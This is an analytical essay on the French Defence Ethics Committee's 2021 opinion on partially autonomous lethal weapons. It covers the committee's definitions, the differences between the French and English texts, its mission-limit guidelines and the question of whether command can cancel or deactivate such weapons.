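# France's Defence Ethics Committee opinion on partially autonomous weapons and the ability to stop them

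## The committee and the question it was asked

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, dated 29 April 2021, is advice to the French minister of the armed forces about weapons that can find or attack targets with little human involvement. The committee advised France to reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it means weapons that can change their own operating rules and go beyond the limits of their mission. It advised accepting partially autonomous lethal weapons, to which a commander assigns certain tasks within limits, as long as safeguards are in place. The advice binds neither the minister nor the armed forces.

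The French original of the opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), uses the acronyms SALA for fully autonomous weapons and SALIA for partially autonomous ones. The official English translation uses LAWS and PALWS. The two texts differ in places. For instance, the first paragraph of the French summary ends by stating that the technological and ethical break is real ("Cette double rupture est avérée"), but the English omits this sentence. That omission matters little, but other differences affect the duty to provide a way of stopping a weapon.

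### An adviser inside the ministry

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, created the committee on 17 July 2019 by an order, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). She chose its 18 members that December and launched it on 10 January 2020. (The English opinion gives the January date as that of the committee's establishment. The French has "installé", which is closer to what happened.)

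The committee examines the ethics of new military technology and of changes in the profession of arms. It may not examine the conduct of current operations or any pending litigation that concerns the ministry. Four officials can send it questions: the minister, the chief of the defence staff, the head of the procurement agency (the Direction générale de l'armement, or DGA) and the ministry's secretary general for administration. The committee can also examine a subject on its own initiative if the chair so decides. It meets in private and delivers its opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. The order does not oblige the minister to follow an opinion or to answer it.

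The minister appoints every member for a three-year term, renewable once. The chair must not work for the ministry, and the vice-chair must be a general officer or an inspector general of the armed forces. Of the other sixteen members, the chief of the defence staff proposes four, the head of procurement proposes two, and the secretary general proposes two. Six more are outsiders whom the minister chooses for their professional, scientific or academic competence.

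Parly chose Bernard Pêcheur as chair. He was a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. He was still chair when a parliamentary committee heard him on 17 December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). The vice-chair was General Henri Bentégeat, chief of the defence staff from 2002 to 2006.

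The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* describes a mix of military and civilian members. Colonel Bruno Paupy had commanded the air force's drone squadron. Aurélie Lecam, a military lawyer, had advised on operations. Michel Gostiaux worked at the DGA centre that handles software, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence in weapons programmes. Cathy Thilly-Soussan, an adviser in the DGA's international development directorate, had been deputy production director for the Rafale fighter. Outside members included a neurologist, a professor of geopolitics who studies cyberspace, a professor of management and the president of the bank Crédit Mutuel. Catherine Tessier, an engineer and research ethics officer at the national aerospace research centre ONERA, had research experience with autonomous systems.

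At least eight of the 18 members held posts in the armed forces or the ministry while the committee was writing the opinion. Their experience is an advantage on a subject that depends so much on how weapons are bought, tested and commanded. But it also means that people from the institutions that would buy and use these weapons helped decide which ones were acceptable. None of the biographies mentions work for a humanitarian organisation or for the campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

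The committee is not fully independent, but it does not simply repeat the government's views either. Its members may see classified information and hear any witness, and Parly told them at the launch that she expected real freedom of tone and thought. The opinion agreed with the government on the central point, calling its renunciation of fully autonomous weapons "unquestionably sound". But it went further than the government, which had renounced only the use of these weapons, by calling for France to refuse to manufacture or export them as well.

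### What the minister had already decided

Before the committee met, the government had already settled half of the question in public by ruling out fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 5 April 2019 at Saclay, south of Paris, Parly (2019) set out the ministry's plans for artificial intelligence in *Intelligence artificielle et défense*. She described lethal autonomous weapons as systems that could act without any human supervision, change the terms of their mission or give themselves new ones. She said France refused to leave decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control, and would not deploy such systems.

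Parly spent most of the speech arguing for more artificial intelligence in the armed forces, though the line about Terminator was widely repeated. She promised 100 million euros a year from 2019 to 2025 for the core technology. Her priorities included robotics and "collaborative combat", in which aircraft, tanks, ships and drones exchange data and act together. This work was to follow three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. She also said that an outright ban could not settle the questions that artificial intelligence raised in military systems.

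Parly said categorically that the weapons she renounced did not exist in any theatre of operations, so France was giving up no weapon it had. She also saw no operational use for them in an army that respects international law. A year later, on 22 July 2020, the deputies Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde presented the results of an inquiry into autonomous weapons, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020). Their report, published by the Assemblée nationale, likewise found that fully autonomous lethal weapons were of no operational interest to the forces. It set the debate in the context of a broader growth of autonomy in weapons, including partial autonomy.

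Parly (2020) gave the committee two subjects at its launch, in *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*. The first was the "enhanced soldier", whose physical or mental performance is improved by technology or drugs. The second was the ethical rules that should apply to autonomous weapons, which she complained people often reduced to "killer robots". She repeated that France would never field killer robots, but other military powers might. The request also had a diplomatic purpose, because the ministry needed considered answers to attacks on military artificial intelligence, which she said were already under way in Europe and internationally.

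The minister wanted initial guidance by the summer of 2020. The opinion, dated some fifteen months after her request, describes that request as one about "autonomous lethal weapon systems", but its own title refers to *integrating autonomy into* lethal weapon systems. The change in wording shows where the committee saw the difficulty. Fully autonomous weapons had already been ruled out, so the practical question was how much autonomy France could put into other weapons.

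### What the opinion contains

To answer it, the committee reviewed the applicable law and the published literature and heard experts and officials. The text has three parts, on what these weapons are, why and when France might use them, and which safeguards they need. It contains six principles, numbered P1 to P6:

- P1: examine the subject in light of the special constitutional, legal and ethical position of the armed forces.
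- P2: keep humans responsible in all circumstances for the design, deployment and use of autonomy in lethal weapons.
- P3: refuse the use, manufacture and export of fully autonomous weapons.
- P4: continue research, partly so that French forces can counter such weapons if an enemy uses them.
- P5: rest the line between the two classes on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use.
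- P6: do not extend the refusal to partially autonomous weapons, provided that human command keeps its role.

The 25 recommendations are more practical. They appear as "guidelines" G1 to G25 in the English text and as "recommandations" R1 to R25 in the French.

| Group | Guidelines | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | G1 | Regular review of the opinion |
| Research | G2–G3 | Monitoring of other states, continued research |
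| Use | G4–G11 | Mission limits, authority of command, machine learning, chain of responsibility |
| Design | G12–G20 | Risk analysis, legal review, human control and deactivation, qualification |
| Training | G21–G25 | Preparation of commanders and operators, awareness among engineers, diplomats and political authorities |

The Defence Ethics Committee offered an analysis grid that political and military leaders could use to make choices about weapons and to argue France's position abroad. It chose not to examine systems case by case, so the opinion gives no verdict on any French weapon. The grid weighs five expected benefits, the "5 Ps": performance, pertinence, precision, protection and permanence (the ability to stay in an area for a long time). The risks to set against them include cyberattack, escalation, blurred responsibility, and the temptation to use force more readily because no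 French soldier is in danger. The grid also lists five guarantees, the "5 Cs": command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. The committee wanted France to consider designing or using a partially autonomous weapon only if all five were in place.

The committee had good reason to work this way. Digital technology changes quickly and weapons stay in service for decades, so a list of approved systems would have become outdated. But the grid's strictness depends on the people who apply it, and they work for the ministry that buys the weapons. The committee did not classify even the real systems it discussed. It noted that the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention, and asked who would answer for the destruction of a non-hostile aircraft, but did not say which class the gun belongs in.

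### What falls inside and outside its scope

The opinion covers the army, the navy, the air force and joint bodies such as the cyberdefence command. It leaves out the gendarmerie, a military force that does much of France's policing, because the committee read its assignment as excluding it.

The opinion also does not cover remotely operated weapons. Its appendix gives the example of the Reaper drone, whose crew works from the ground over a communications link instead of on board. Such an aircraft may still have some automatic functions, such as returning to base when the link fails, but these do not bring it within the opinion's scope.

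The exclusion of decision-support software matters more. The committee reasoned that such software is not lethal in itself, even when it plays a part in combat, and that its ethical problems could be studied separately. The opinion therefore covers a program that identifies a target as part of a weapon that can then engage on its own, but not one that suggests a target to an officer who decides whether to fire. The committee lists blind trust in machines among the risks of partially autonomous weapons. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes presents much the same problem, but the opinion does not deal with that case. It also excludes soldiers' digital equipment. The Comité d'éthique de la défense later recorded that the minister had already requested a separate opinion on that subject in January 2021.

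The opinion covers cyber weapons when their effects can kill. The committee's examples are an attack on a power plant or a hospital, and the hijacking of a lethal weapon through its computers. "Weapon system" therefore includes software and networks as well as missiles and vehicles, whether on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace.

### The law the committee worked from

Much of the opinion's reasoning rests on the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the president and the government through military leaders to the soldier who fires. Responsibility passes down this chain with the orders. French military rules make commanders fully responsible for the orders they give, and forbid anyone to give or carry out an unlawful one. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes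 by forces under their effective control, if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot be a link in this chain because, the committee says, a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility, so the people who authorise its use remain answerable.

International humanitarian law is the body of rules that limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols. Four of its rules matter most here:

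- *Distinction*: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such.
- *Proportionality*: do not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- *Precaution*: take feasible steps to spare civilians.
- *Humanity*: do not inflict superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

The committee adds necessity, the rule that soldiers use only the force their mission requires. These rules call for judgement, which the committee doubted that engineers could program. A footnote in the opinion illustrates why with the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. The right decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings, and even trained soldiers do not always resolve such a case the same way.

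States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon. Parly credited France with raising the subject there in 2013. Government experts have met on it in Geneva since 2014, and Enemark observes in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that disputes over how broadly to define autonomy have often delayed them. The committee appended to its opinion eleven guiding principles from these talks, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them.

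The remaining legal idea, which is specific to France, is the constitutional principle of the "nécessaire libre disposition de la force armée", meaning that the state must have its armed forces freely at its command. The committee derives it from four articles of the Constitution. Article 5 makes the president the guarantor of national independence and territorial integrity, and Article 15 makes the president head of the armed forces. Article 20 puts the armed forces at the government's disposal, and Article 21 makes the prime minister responsible for national defence.

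The opinion also cites two decisions of the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws against the Constitution. Decision 2014-432 QPC of 28 November 2014 concerned a rule that kept serving soldiers out of local elected office, and decision 2014-450 QPC of 27 February 2015 concerned a disciplinary penalty that confined soldiers to their unit outside duty hours. In both, the Council used the principle to explain why the law may restrict soldiers' rights more than those of other citizens. The committee extended the principle from the obedience of soldiers to weapons.

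It is a sensible extension, although no court had made it. If a weapon can rewrite its own mission, part of France's armed force is no longer at the disposal of the people the Constitution puts in charge of it. The committee uses the principle to reject fully autonomous weapons and to set a condition for accepting partially autonomous ones. The principle also implies, although the opinion never states this explicitly, that a government that cannot recall or halt a weapon after launch loses some of its freedom to dispose of that weapon for as long as it operates.

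## How the opinion separates fully from partially autonomous weapons

The committee sorted weapons by who sets their operating rules and whether the software can change those rules, not by whether a person approves each shot. The class it accepted can therefore include a weapon that finds and attacks a target without further orders, which many people would call a killer robot.

### The two definitions

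In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to set one's own rules. The Defence Ethics Committee held that no machine has this ability, because people write its software, including any rule that lets the software disregard other rules. The committee instead used a definition from robotics, in which a machine has *decision-making autonomy* if it computes and performs non-trivial actions in a changing environment, independently of any other agent but within a specification that people wrote.

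Under paragraph 52, a lethal weapon is *fully autonomous* if it meets two conditions:

- Its programming allows it to change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the employment framework. That framework consists of the target, limits of time and space, constraints and rules of engagement that command sets for a mission.
- It can compute a decision to act without any situation assessment by command, that is, without a commander first reasoning about all the factors in the military situation.

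A weapon must meet both conditions to count as fully autonomous. The French text also links them, because the weapon computes its decision using "cette programmation" ("this programming"), the programming that lets it change its rules. The English translation omits those words, so the two conditions look like separate abilities.

In paragraph 118, the committee accepts that a partially autonomous weapon may carry machine-learning software that can change its rules during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. The ability to change rules makes a weapon fully autonomous only if the changes can take it outside its employment framework. Software that adjusts how a drone searches an area is acceptable in principle, but software that can enlarge the area is not.

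A weapon is *partially autonomous* if command, after assessing the situation and on its own responsibility, can assign it tasks in critical functions. The committee's examples of these functions are identification, classification, interception and engagement. Command must limit the tasks in time and space and attach conditions to them. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or intrinsic characteristics that prevent failures and misuse, and that keep command from giving up situation assessment and reporting. (For "misuse" the French has "détournements", a word the committee also uses for the hijacking of a weapon by computer attack, so the safeguards should cover hackers as well as careless users.)

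Because engagement is on the list, a commander may leave the act of opening fire to the machine. Some accounts describe partially autonomous weapons as more limited than this. The deputy Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, says the final decision to engage remains human. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), himself a member of the committee, writes in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that they "cannot take lethal initiatives". The committee's opinion says they cannot take lethal initiatives that would alter their functional scope, so they can take lethal initiatives within that scope.

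The definitions also leave a gap. A weapon with fixed rules but no safeguards is not fully autonomous, because it cannot go beyond its framework, and it is not partially autonomous either, because it lacks the safeguards. The committee did not name this kind of weapon, and its formal refusal does not cover it. Such a weapon should still count as unacceptable, since the committee wanted France to consider partially autonomous weapons only with every guarantee in place.

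### Deactivation on the doctrine centre's scale

An appendix to the opinion reproduces a four-level scale from the CICDE, the French forces' joint centre for concepts, doctrine and experimentation.

| Level | Division of work | Connection with command |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | A distant crew does everything that a crew on board would do | The crew works over a communications link |
| Supervised | Basic tasks such as navigation and aiming are automatic; an operator decides on high-level tasks | The operator monitors the situation constantly |
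| Semi-autonomous | Basic and high-level tasks are automatic, under programming that only people can change | For mobile systems, links allow command to set, change or halt the mission |
| Fully autonomous | The system may go beyond its initial programming, which can change without human intervention | None, so command can neither control nor deactivate the system |

The semi-autonomous level is closest to the committee's partially autonomous weapon. The doctrine centre counts target designation and weapon engagement as high-level tasks, so a semi-autonomous system can perform them too.

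The last row makes the ability to stop a weapon part of the boundary between full and partial autonomy. The doctrine centre describes a fully autonomous system as one that is not subordinate to the chain of command and "cannot therefore be controlled or deactivated", so a system that command can switch off does not fit the description.

The committee's own definition does not mention deactivation, so it could classify some weapons differently from the doctrine centre's scale. Suppose a weapon's software can rewrite its mission, but the weapon also has a reliable off switch. Under paragraph 52 it is fully autonomous and France should refuse it, but on the doctrine centre's scale it falls short of full autonomy. The committee does not discuss such a case, but paragraph 52 should prevail because it contains the definition the committee adopted for its own reasoning. Otherwise a manufacturer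 could make a self-directing weapon acceptable just by adding an off switch.

A weapon is not ruled out just because it lacks a working switch. A partially autonomous system may complete its whole mission out of contact with command, as long as it stays within the last framework command gave it.

### Where particular weapons fall

The committee classifies a sea mine that detects a warship and explodes as *automated*, rather than fully or partially autonomous, because it is a simple mechanism with one main sensor and one main reaction. The proximity fuze of an air-to-air missile, which sets off the warhead when it senses an object nearby, falls in the same category.

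The reasoning is a little untidy. In its summary, the committee describes automated weapons as those in which automation performs low-level, non-critical functions, but a mine performs the most critical function there is and counts as automated only because it is simple. A mine may also be impossible to stop, yet it still falls outside the committee's refusal of fully autonomous weapons. The committee notes in a footnote that armed forces are still searching for underwater mines from the first half of the twentieth century.

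The Reaper drone is outside the opinion's scope because it is remotely operated. The French naval analyst Pelliard points out in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes* that such a system can move and navigate in most situations with little human involvement, but needs an operator to carry out its mission.

A loitering munition is harder to place. It flies over an area until it finds something to attack, and then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to search a square ten kilometres wide for two hours and to attack any rocket launcher it recognises:

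1. The munition must distinguish launchers from lorries in changing surroundings, so it is more than automated.
2. The commander has assessed the situation and fixed the area, the time and the type of target, so the munition can qualify as partially autonomous if it has the required safeguards.
3. If its software could extend the search beyond the square, or add radar vans to the list of targets, without command assessing the situation, it would be fully autonomous.

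No person chooses the particular launcher or checks who is standing next to it before the munition dives, and the committee's tests do not require anyone to.

Jeangène Vilmer classes several real weapons as partially autonomous, including two loitering munitions, the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, and the American drone ship Sea Hunter. But the UN Panel of Experts on Libya had called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon in a report of 8 March 2021, which the campaign group Article 36 quotes in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The panel wrote that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection, which it summed up as "fire, forget and find".

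The two labels come from different tests. A weapon without a data connection is not fully autonomous in the committee's sense unless its software can also go beyond the mission. Jeangène Vilmer's example shows only that the Kargu-2 is not fully autonomous. To be acceptable, it would also need the safeguards the committee requires, and he gives no evidence that it has them.

### The four reasons for refusal

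Principle P3 gives the grounds for refusing to use, manufacture or export fully autonomous weapons. The Comité d'éthique de la défense adds in the body of the French opinion that it means "systèmes pleinement autonomes" (fully autonomous systems). The French summary and the English version omit this phrase, but it confirms that the committee intended a narrow class.

The committee's first reason is that these weapons would break the chain of command. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a weapon that rewrites its mission does things that nobody ordered. The committee held the people who authorise a machine's use responsible in all circumstances, so they would still answer for these acts but would no longer control them. President Macron, by contrast, said in 2018 that such weapons would "abolish all accountability", as Jeangène Vilmer recalls.

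The constitutional argument, which rests on the state's free command of its armed forces, is hard to apply only to fully autonomous weapons, since a government cannot recall many simpler weapons after launch either. The committee could reply that the government exercised control when it set the weapon's task. That reply is convincing for a torpedo with one target and a few minutes to run, but less so for a machine that patrols a large area for weeks, even if its rules never change.

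The committee claims, more cautiously, that fully autonomous weapons would give no assurance of complying with international humanitarian law. This claim is more convincing for some rules than for others. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, the Swiss parliamentarian Cottier (2023) thought that a well-designed weapon could comply with the rule of distinction if it struck only military targets. But he thought that proportionality calls for human judgement, because it involves weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and that precaution requires users to be able to foresee how the weapon will react.

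A fully autonomous weapon does worst on foreseeability, because engineers cannot test in advance the rules it will adopt later. This objection is about technology, so it may weaken as technology improves. Pelliard expects that autonomous systems will one day be statistically more reliable than people in opening fire, although he thinks this will be very hard to prove.

The last reason is military ethics, which covers honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity. The Defence Ethics Committee feared that letting a machine open fire could cause a crisis of identity or cohesion in the armed forces. However, command may give a partially autonomous weapon the same task, and the committee found nothing inherently contrary to honour or dignity in using one. Its concern in P3 is the dignity of French soldiers. Cottier raises a broader concern, that letting machines "decide" to kill a human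 being is a problem for human dignity. On Cottier's view, the same objection applies to a partially autonomous weapon whenever no person has chosen the victim.

The committee's case for treating fully and partially autonomous weapons differently rests mostly on its arguments about command and the Constitution. Its ethical and humanitarian arguments also apply, to some extent, to the weapons it accepted.

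### Why good use is not enough

Under Principle P5, fully and partially autonomous weapons differ in nature, and the difference lies in the place of humans in certain critical functions. The distinction cannot depend only on people using a weapon properly. Otherwise, the same machine could count as partially autonomous under a careful officer and fully autonomous under a careless one. The committee therefore also wanted safeguards, such as devices, technical qualification and certification, or design features.

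The English and French versions of principle P5 differ on which safeguards are necessary. The French has "garanties techniques *ou* organisationnelles" (technical or organisational), while the English has "technical *and* organisational safeguards". Paragraph 55, which leads up to the principle, has "or" in both languages, so the English text is inconsistent within a few lines. In the French P5, the distinction "doit" (must) rest on safeguards, while the English has only "should".

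The French text is the original, so it is the better guide to what the committee meant, and it uses "ou" ("or") each time. With "or", P5 alone would allow the ministry to rely on procedures, such as confirming an order by two separate means, whereas "and" would require both a technical measure and rules for the people who use the weapon.

In both languages, the definition of a partially autonomous weapon still requires "technical safeguards or intrinsic characteristics", and it does not mention organisational measures. Together, the provisions require some protection in the weapon itself and let the ministry decide how much to add through procedure. That protection need not be a means of stopping the weapon, since a design that reliably keeps the weapon inside a set area could also satisfy the definition.

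Paragraph 55 also explains why the committee did not want to rely on fully autonomous weapons being used well. Such a weapon can go beyond its specification, and the committee could not rule out that, in exceptional cases, this would bring an operational advantage and so be acceptable to command. In the loitering munition example, a rocket launcher might drive out of the ten-kilometre square. Command could set a new framework and let the munition follow, but if the software could follow the launcher without permission, a commander might welcome the result.

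The English version says that going beyond the specification could "be an acceptable option". This makes more sense as a warning than as an exception to the refusal. The next sentence begins the committee's conclusion that the dividing line must *therefore* rest on safeguards, because commanders may be tempted to do this. The French is also more guarded, saying that going beyond the specification might *appear* to command to be an admissible option ("pourrait apparaître comme une option recevable").

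Still, the committee does not say in this paragraph that command must reject the option, so someone could argue for an exception. Pribetich describes how governments might exploit such an opening by building weapons just short of the legal limit and keeping the ability to switch quickly to greater autonomy in wartime. He compares this, with reservations, to the thresholds in nuclear regimes. A safeguard that technicians can remove with a software update would do little to prevent such a switch.

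### The dispute over the narrow definition

Where the line falls between fully and partially autonomous weapons matters even more because principle P6 would protect partially autonomous weapons from future refusals in both French and international law. This protection would apply only if human command keeps its role in a way that respects the Constitution, the chain of command and humanitarian law.

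The French is also looser in paragraph 67, just before P6. The English text accepts these weapons because their autonomy is limited *and* their use remains under the control of the chain of command, while the French has "ou" (or). On its own, the French wording would allow limited autonomy to justify a weapon that nobody controls after launch, although the condition in P6 still applies.

Critics object that the refused class is so extreme that almost no weapon falls into it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as those that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention, so that the user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what they will strike. The loitering munition in the example is autonomous by this definition. An off switch would not change that because, as Cottier notes, people may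 retain a general power to deactivate an autonomous weapon.

Cottier reports that the US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. He reserves "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has chosen. Even the French deputies who reported in 2020 defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. That definition also seems to cover the munition.

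The committee notes in the appendix that the ICRC considers some systems autonomous that the doctrine centre calls semi-autonomous, and that this difference affects how certain weapons already in service are classified.

Campaign groups have long wanted a wider ban. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, an article on the website AI-Regulation, says the group Article 36 called for a ban on all military systems capable of autonomous targeting and firing. The article describes the committee's approach as in line with such calls, but this is true only of the words "fully autonomous", because the ban Article 36 wanted would cover many of the weapons the committee accepted. Human Rights Watch (2018) had already devoted a chapter to France's "trouble jeu" (murky game), with headings on a president "categorically opposed" to killer robots and on a weak position at the United Nations.

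The refusal of fully autonomous weapons did not require France to give up any existing weapon, but the country already uses partially autonomous ones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, which summarises a report by French senators.

Jeangène Vilmer, who directed the ministry's strategic research institute when he wrote, asked whether France was rejecting something nobody wanted in order to legitimise the weapons it did want. He called this a legitimate concern, but replied that the committee had no such intention and wanted to make the debate more rigorous. He argued that people treat autonomy as all or nothing, when in practice it enters weapons by degrees. Separating out the extreme case, in his view, allows the discussion to move to partially autonomous weapons, whose legitimacy depends on meeting a number of criteria.

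He is right that a narrow refusal can be part of a sound policy. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons widely, but wants to prohibit only some of them and restrict others. Cottier likewise proposes a ban on weapons without meaningful human control and a legal framework for the rest. The committee similarly rejects fully autonomous weapons and sets conditions for partially autonomous ones.

His reply is weaker on legitimacy. Others could use the committee's definitions in ways it did not intend, and the opinion's heading describes partially autonomous weapons as systems that "may prove necessary and legitimate in certain circumstances". P6 would also protect the whole class from a future ban. His description of autonomy as entering by degrees is also in some tension with the "difference in nature" in P5, because if autonomy is gradual, a small upgrade can make a partially autonomous weapon fully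 autonomous.

The objection is therefore right that refusing fully autonomous weapons does little by itself to restrain France. The conditions on partially autonomous weapons could still restrain it, but they would have to be strict, and in 2021 they were only advice.

French deputies were still arguing about the distinction in July 2026, when they debated a resolution in favour of a treaty. In *Amendement n° AE9*, Lecoq (2026) proposed deleting the passage that exempted partially autonomous weapons, arguing that the distinction risked causing confusion, but did not move the amendment. At the committee meeting recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), the deputy Vincent Ledoux welcomed the distinction as a clarification. Pribetich, the rapporteur, said at the meeting that human control must include the power to halt a system before it uses lethal force. The Defence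 Ethics Committee did not include that power in its definition of an acceptable weapon.

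## The mission limits set by command, and who may change or cancel them

Guidelines G5 to G9 and G11 turn the committee's demand for limits on partially autonomous weapons into practical rules for the people who plan, run and, if necessary, cancel a mission.

Suppose a French brigade sends eight armed drones to hold a river crossing for six hours. The army may soon have the equipment for a similar mission. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, the Pendragon project should give it a first robotic combat unit from the summer of 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones that can carry out missions "en totale autonomie" (in total autonomy). That phrase alone does not make the unit fully autonomous as the committee defines the term.

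### From doctrine to the limits of one mission

Under paragraph 108 of the opinion, the instructions start with an employment doctrine, which the military writes before a service chief brings a weapon into service. The doctrine fixes how the weapon fits into the chain of command. Under G10, it should also describe the functions in which software makes decisions, and the conditions and limits for using those functions. Doctrine for the drones might let brigade commanders use them against vehicles, but only with a trained crew on duty throughout the flight.

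Each operation order specifies who is responsible for opening fire, given the theatre, the missions and the surroundings. In the example, the brigade commander is responsible for approving drone missions and a captain for running them.

Last comes the employment framework, which G6 requires for every mission. The brigade commander might set this one:

- *Target:* armoured vehicles approaching the crossing from the east.
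- *Space:* a rectangle five kilometres long and three wide.
- *Time:* from six in the morning until noon.
- *Constraint:* no attack within 300 metres of the village on the west bank.
- *Rules of engagement:* attack only vehicle types on an approved list.

In the French version of G6, the Comité d'éthique de la défense calls it "impératif" that command set a framework, while the English translation uses the weaker "should". Both versions also bar a weapon from having the *capacity* to leave its framework without the chain of command intervening, so G6 applies to engineers and buyers as well as commanders. If the drones' software could enlarge the rectangle by itself, the ministry would breach G6 by fielding them, even if that function were never used.

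### What the drones may do by themselves

Inside the rectangle, the drones may find, classify and attack an armoured vehicle without further human approval. They may also share the work, so a drone that is low on ammunition can pass a target to another drone.

G8 limits this sharing by barring one weapon from giving another a mission outside the initial framework unless the chain of command validates it. Without such a rule, a group of weapons could exceed its limits as missions passed from one weapon to the next, even if each weapon followed the instructions it received. This danger is plausible because paragraph 118 of the opinion envisages software that can change the rules of other weapons during a mission.

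The two versions of G8 differ slightly. The English covers any mission that "departs from" the initial framework, while the French covers one "excédant" (exceeding) it. If one drone told another to watch a single road, the narrower task would not exceed the framework, but a strict reader of the English might say it departs from the framework. Only the English specifies *prior* validation, but the French must mean the same, because the guideline is meant to prevent such handovers and approval after an attack would come too late to do that.

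Neither version deals with weapons that operate under different frameworks. For example, one of the eight drones might find a target outside its own framework but inside that of a neighbouring battalion's drone, which has permission to attack further east. The cautious approach is for someone in command to approve passing the target on, since nobody assessed the two missions together.

A weapon's behaviour can also drift if its software learns during the mission. Suppose several enemy vehicles come out of the same wood, and the drones' software begins to treat anything leaving that wood as more likely to be hostile. The rectangle and the target list stay the same, but a farmer who drives a tractor out of the wood is now in more danger than at six o'clock. The Defence Ethics Committee warned that uncontrolled learning could lead to unexpected behaviour outside the intended framework, and this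 example suggests it could also do harm within that framework.

The committee's response is weaker than its warning. G9 does not forbid learning during a mission, or its use to compute new tasks. The committee asks for clear conditions, but does not list any or say who should set them. Paragraph 119 gives more guidance, though the English and French versions differ again. In English, machine learning "should be kept for off-line use", so that people keep control of the data and of changes to the system. In the softer French version, certain design principles "préconisent plutôt" (tend to recommend) postponing further learning.

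Jeangène Vilmer summarises the rule more strictly than the committee wrote it. In his version, what a weapon learns during a mission should not be used to program new tasks unless a human is involved. This is clearer than G9, and the ministry could apply it fairly easily by recording data in flight and retraining the software after the drones land.

### A target outside the limits

At ten o'clock, one drone's camera picks up a lorry carrying a mortar, beside a farm two kilometres beyond the eastern edge of the permitted rectangle. The crew is shelling French soldiers near the crossing. The lorry's type is also not on the list.

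1. The drone may keep the lorry in view and report it. It may not attack the lorry or follow it beyond the rectangle, however obviously hostile the crew is.
2. It may not pass the target to another of the eight drones, because G8 closes that route.
3. The captain must alert whoever has authority to set a new framework, and may act alone only if the operation order delegates that authority.
4. The person with authority must assess the situation, including who is in the farmhouse and whether artillery could deal with the mortar instead.
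5. That person may then keep the framework as it is, validate a new one that covers the lorry and the farm, or cancel the mission.
6. If contact fails before the decision arrives, the drones stay bound by their last framework, so they go on guarding the crossing and leave the mortar alone.

A new framework must also stay within the drones' field of employment, the wider range of uses for which they have been qualified. If the drones have not been qualified for attacks near buildings, the brigade commander cannot authorise such an attack by redrawing the rectangle.

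G7 governs the third and fifth steps, and here the translation matters more. The French begins "Quelle que soit l'urgence de la situation opérationnelle" ("however urgent the operational situation"), so validation can't be skipped even in an emergency. The English has "In any urgent operational situation", which sounds like a special procedure for emergencies and leaves it unclear whether a change of framework also needs explicit validation when there is no urgency. The French covers both cases, so it is the better basis for a procedure.

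G5 also has a wider scope in French. In the English version, only the chain of command may change the "targets" of a mission in progress, but the French word, "objectifs", can mean targets or objectives. On the broader reading, G5 would also let only the chain of command change the mission's purpose, for instance from holding the crossing to pursuing a retreating enemy, even if the list of vehicles stayed the same.

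### Calling off the mission

The mortar example is about whether the drones respect their limits. It is a harder problem when the limits go out of date. Suppose that at eleven o'clock civilians begin to flee across the river, on foot and in lorries, among the armoured vehicles. The framework still permits attacks on the armoured vehicles, and the drones would break none of its geographical or time limits by continuing, so somebody has to intervene.

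Under G5, only the chain of command may cancel a mission. The Assemblée nationale's 2020 report on autonomous weapons had already argued, under the heading "Ni Rambo, ni Terminator", that every lethal weapon system must fit into a chain of command. However, G5 does not require that cancellation be possible. In an appendix of questions for the legal review, the Defence Ethics Committee asks how reversible a weapon's missions should be and up to what point the chain of command should be able to cancel the weapon's action, leaving the answers to be settled for each weapon.

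Others have asked for more. A draft resolution before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) starts from the legal duty of precaution and concludes that users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary. One of the assembly's committees adopted the draft unanimously. In the river example, its wording would require a working means of cancellation, whereas G5 would be satisfied as long as nobody outside the chain of command tried to cancel. (The devices that could carry out the order are a separate matter.)

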